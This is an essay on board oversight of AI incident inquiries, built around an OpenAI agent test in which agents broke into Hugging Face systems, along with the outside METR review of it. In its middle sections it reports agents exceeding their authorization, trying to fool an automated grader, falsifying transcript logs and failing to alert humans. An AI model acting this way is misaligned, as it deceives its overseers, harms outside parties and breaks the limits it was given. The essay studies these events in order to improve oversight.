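Some people will object that a board should not run an inquiry like this because directors lack the skill, and they have a point. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Reading one transcript of five million tokens would take a person about six weeks full-time, and there were more than a thousand transcripts.

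However, a board can commission work that it cannot do itself. Directors on audit committees hire accountants without being able to audit a bank themselves. The specialists who studied the Hugging Face transcripts couldn't read them all either, and gave most of the reading to AI models. Directors have to choose the questions and notice when an answer doesn't address them. A director with no training in machine learning can ask who decided that the test could continue and what the company's rules required, and can tell whether anyone has answered.

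When the committee hires experts to investigate, directors who know nothing about the subject may be unable to tell a careful expert from a confident one. The committee therefore needs at least one member who can challenge the experts, or a second expert to check a sample of their work. In most serious cases, managers should contain the danger and preserve the records, and the committee should then take over and hire the experts itself.

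### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside specialists, but management's agreement with them left out most of what a board would need to know. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use.

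OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. All seven were about the models and the test. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but none covered what staff did about it. The agreement also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair.

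| What the investigators received | What they did not receive |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning | More than one transcript from before 6 July |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board in July | The messages on the board that agents used in June |
| Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the data | Use of the research model behind most of the intrusion |
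| Further sets of data when they asked | Direct access to the data in OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A mandate to examine how staff had responded |

Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers' access to the research model. The missing messages from June are harder to explain. OpenAI told METR that it erased the old message board when it switched to a new server on 6 July. But its technical report says it preserved the old server's storage, so copies of the messages may exist. METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance that METR had missed nothing critical between 26 June and 6 July.

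OpenAI was also generous with access. METR's investigators had planned to stay for two days, and on their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out that the selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more than a thousand others. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, METR would have based its conclusions on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually saw.

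### What the outsiders added

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also explained their motives more fully than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents inferred Hugging Face might host models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. According to METR, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their records to check how they had got their answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

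The two explanations overlap. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% seemed to care most about the grader. METR warns that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Still, the difference matters to a board. If agents were looking for answers, the company might need to guard its test answers better. If they were trying to deceive whoever checked their work, directors should ask what else in the company depends on models reporting honestly.

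The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none of them did so.

Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were minor tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that it had missed a better forgery. Investigators therefore cannot assume that an agent's log is accurate. They should compare it with records the agent could not have changed.

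### The limits of the inquiry

METR was unusually open about the limits of its work. Its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and it sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not exclude the possibility that it had lied in its analysis. Another company's model might have been a better judge, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have repeated part of the analysis on OpenAI's computers.

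OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in public, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the published text notes it. Readers can't check this, but the assurance at least comes from an organization outside OpenAI.

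METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgments about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing public suggests that they are wrong to. But evaluators who hope for another invitation are not fully independent, even when they work for free. A right to publish, guaranteed before they have found anything, would reduce the pressure.

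Important facts were still missing after both reports came out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the instructions only in general terms. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking that report's claims. So the public has an independent account of what the agents did for about a week in July, but only OpenAI's account of what its employees did.

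OpenAI's later agreements with outsiders are better in some respects. On 16 November it signed up four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement still falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

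Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction would be a serious handicap in an inquiry into a breach, because investigators mostly have to ask people to find out who knew about a skipped test. It is tolerable for a study of models, where most of the evidence is in data.

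### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's directors had commissioned an inquiry into people's conduct before. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days under an agreement that replaced most of the directors. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Over about three months, the firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents.

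On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing WilmerHale's findings. The firm had concluded that the old board acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticized the old board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board declared full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

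WilmerHale could question the people METR had no mandate to ask about, and it reported to directors rather than to the executives under review. But the public could not see the evidence for its conclusions. Former directors had accused Altman of misleading them, and the summary doesn't show which accusations the firm investigated, which it believed or why it thought them insufficient. Employees who reportedly had no confidential way to give evidence could not tell whether the firm had missed anything they knew. The committee's independence was also questionable, because its members owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. They may still have judged him fairly, but a fuller report would have let others assess whether they did.

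General Motors' directors had published far more ten years earlier. The report they commissioned from Anton Valukas on the ignition switch runs to more than 300 pages and names the engineers and lawyers involved. Because the report was public, critics were able to challenge it as too kind to senior managers.

### Why lawyers prefer silence

A company often has a legal reason to publish little, because it wants to protect its privilege. Under American law, a company can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects documents that lawyers and their helpers prepare for a lawsuit. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what ordinary employees, as well as senior executives, tell the company's lawyers. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A plaintiff can still obtain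 the access log that shows a skipped test, but perhaps not the lawyer's notes of what the team leader said about it.

Legal privilege can help an inquiry, because a company will look harder for its own mistakes if its opponents in court don't automatically get the findings. It gives less protection to the employees interviewed, because the privilege belongs to the company, which can later give the interview notes to a prosecutor without their consent.

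If a company publishes its lawyers' findings, it may lose the legal protection for those findings and sometimes for related documents. After a hacker stole customers' data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report on the theft. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A cautious lawyer would conclude that fewer people should read such reports, and would restrict access even for the engineers who could prevent another theft.

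OpenAI describes CrowdStrike, the security company that helped it after the intrusion, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". The phrase suggests that OpenAI may claim privilege for some of CrowdStrike's work. That is a normal precaution for a company that expects to be sued, but the most detailed outside review of OpenAI's security may never become public as a result.

A board can avoid much of this conflict by separately commissioning a factual report, which everyone involved knows from the start will be published, and confidential legal advice on what the company may owe and to whom. General Motors did something similar. It published Valukas's findings, and in 2015 a federal judge still let it withhold his team's interview notes from people suing it.

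Legislators could go further by adapting a rule from American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes what it thinks caused them. Section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts admit its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would let developers discuss causes more freely, while injured people could still use the facts.

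All directors should receive the full report of the findings, except any whose own conduct is under investigation. Outsiders whose systems a model entered need to learn, before the inquiry ends, the facts that would help them protect themselves. Employees who run tests should learn the causes of any breach in enough detail to recognize them next time. The public version can leave out trade secrets, personal details and instructions that would help an attacker. The committee should approve each redaction, because managers may find it hard to tell confidential information from information that is only embarrassing.

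### What OpenAI discloses and when

OpenAI's September 2026 framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models offers a faster way to publish findings. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could put several cases in one report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that one of the company's own incidents, a wiki full of agents, does not fit neatly into either category.

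Under the framework, investigators work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. Published reports cover the events, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the problem, according to ITPro. OpenAI intends to publish even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behavior. The framework is an improvement. In September, OpenAI disclosed that a model had uploaded a file in order to cite it, nearly four months after the company learned of the incident. Under the framework's targets for simpler cases, the public would probably have heard in June.

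The first reports were also fairly candid. One describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. But OpenAI warned that the six reports did not cover every case it knew about or reflect the full range or severity of those cases, so readers can't tell whether the reports include the worst ones.

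Under the framework, OpenAI's own staff choose which cases to investigate and publish, and no outsider is known to review the cases they decline. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Complex cases have no timetable, so an incident as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion could stay under investigation indefinitely.

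The framework also covers only what models do, so OpenAI could follow it perfectly and never disclose a breach by its own staff.

### What a sufficient inquiry needs

An inquiry should begin with a written scope covering which rules applied, whether anyone broke them and who knew. METR had clear, written questions, but none was about OpenAI's employees, so its 91-page report could not help directors decide whether staff had broken the rules. The committee should write the questions itself and let the investigators add to them if they find something unexpected.

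A committee's investigators should have the power to copy any record and interview any employee without a manager in the room. METR could request data but not collect it, and it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the days after 26 June. The committee should also promise in writing that nobody will suffer for giving honest answers. OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact for METR's inquiry about five weeks after METR published. The two sides dispute the reason, but the next person in that role may well be more guarded.

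Nobody should judge their own conduct. OpenAI kept the review of its response to the early signals internal and set the scope of the only outside report. The people who handled the June alert, and the managers above them, should give evidence and correct factual errors, but they should not choose the investigation's questions or approve its conclusions.

The inquiry also needs a deadline. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents but did not say when it would finish. The WilmerHale review took about three months and METR's work took four weeks, so a committee could reasonably ask for a first account within 30 days and a final report within 90. If the investigators need longer, the directors should vote on an extension and record why.

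When the committee closes the case, it should record its reasons, including the evidence it relied on and what the investigators could not establish. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review gave the conclusions but almost none of the evidence. It would have been little help to a later director trying to tell whether a new complaint about Altman repeated an old one.

Finally, someone has to check that the company does what it promised. Altman pledged employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed two months later granted something narrower. For each recommendation, the committee should name the person responsible, set a deadline, and then have an auditor test the result. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the auditor should put an agent in a sandbox and see whether it can still reach the internet or leave a note for another agent, rather than only ask whether the sandboxes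 are fixed.
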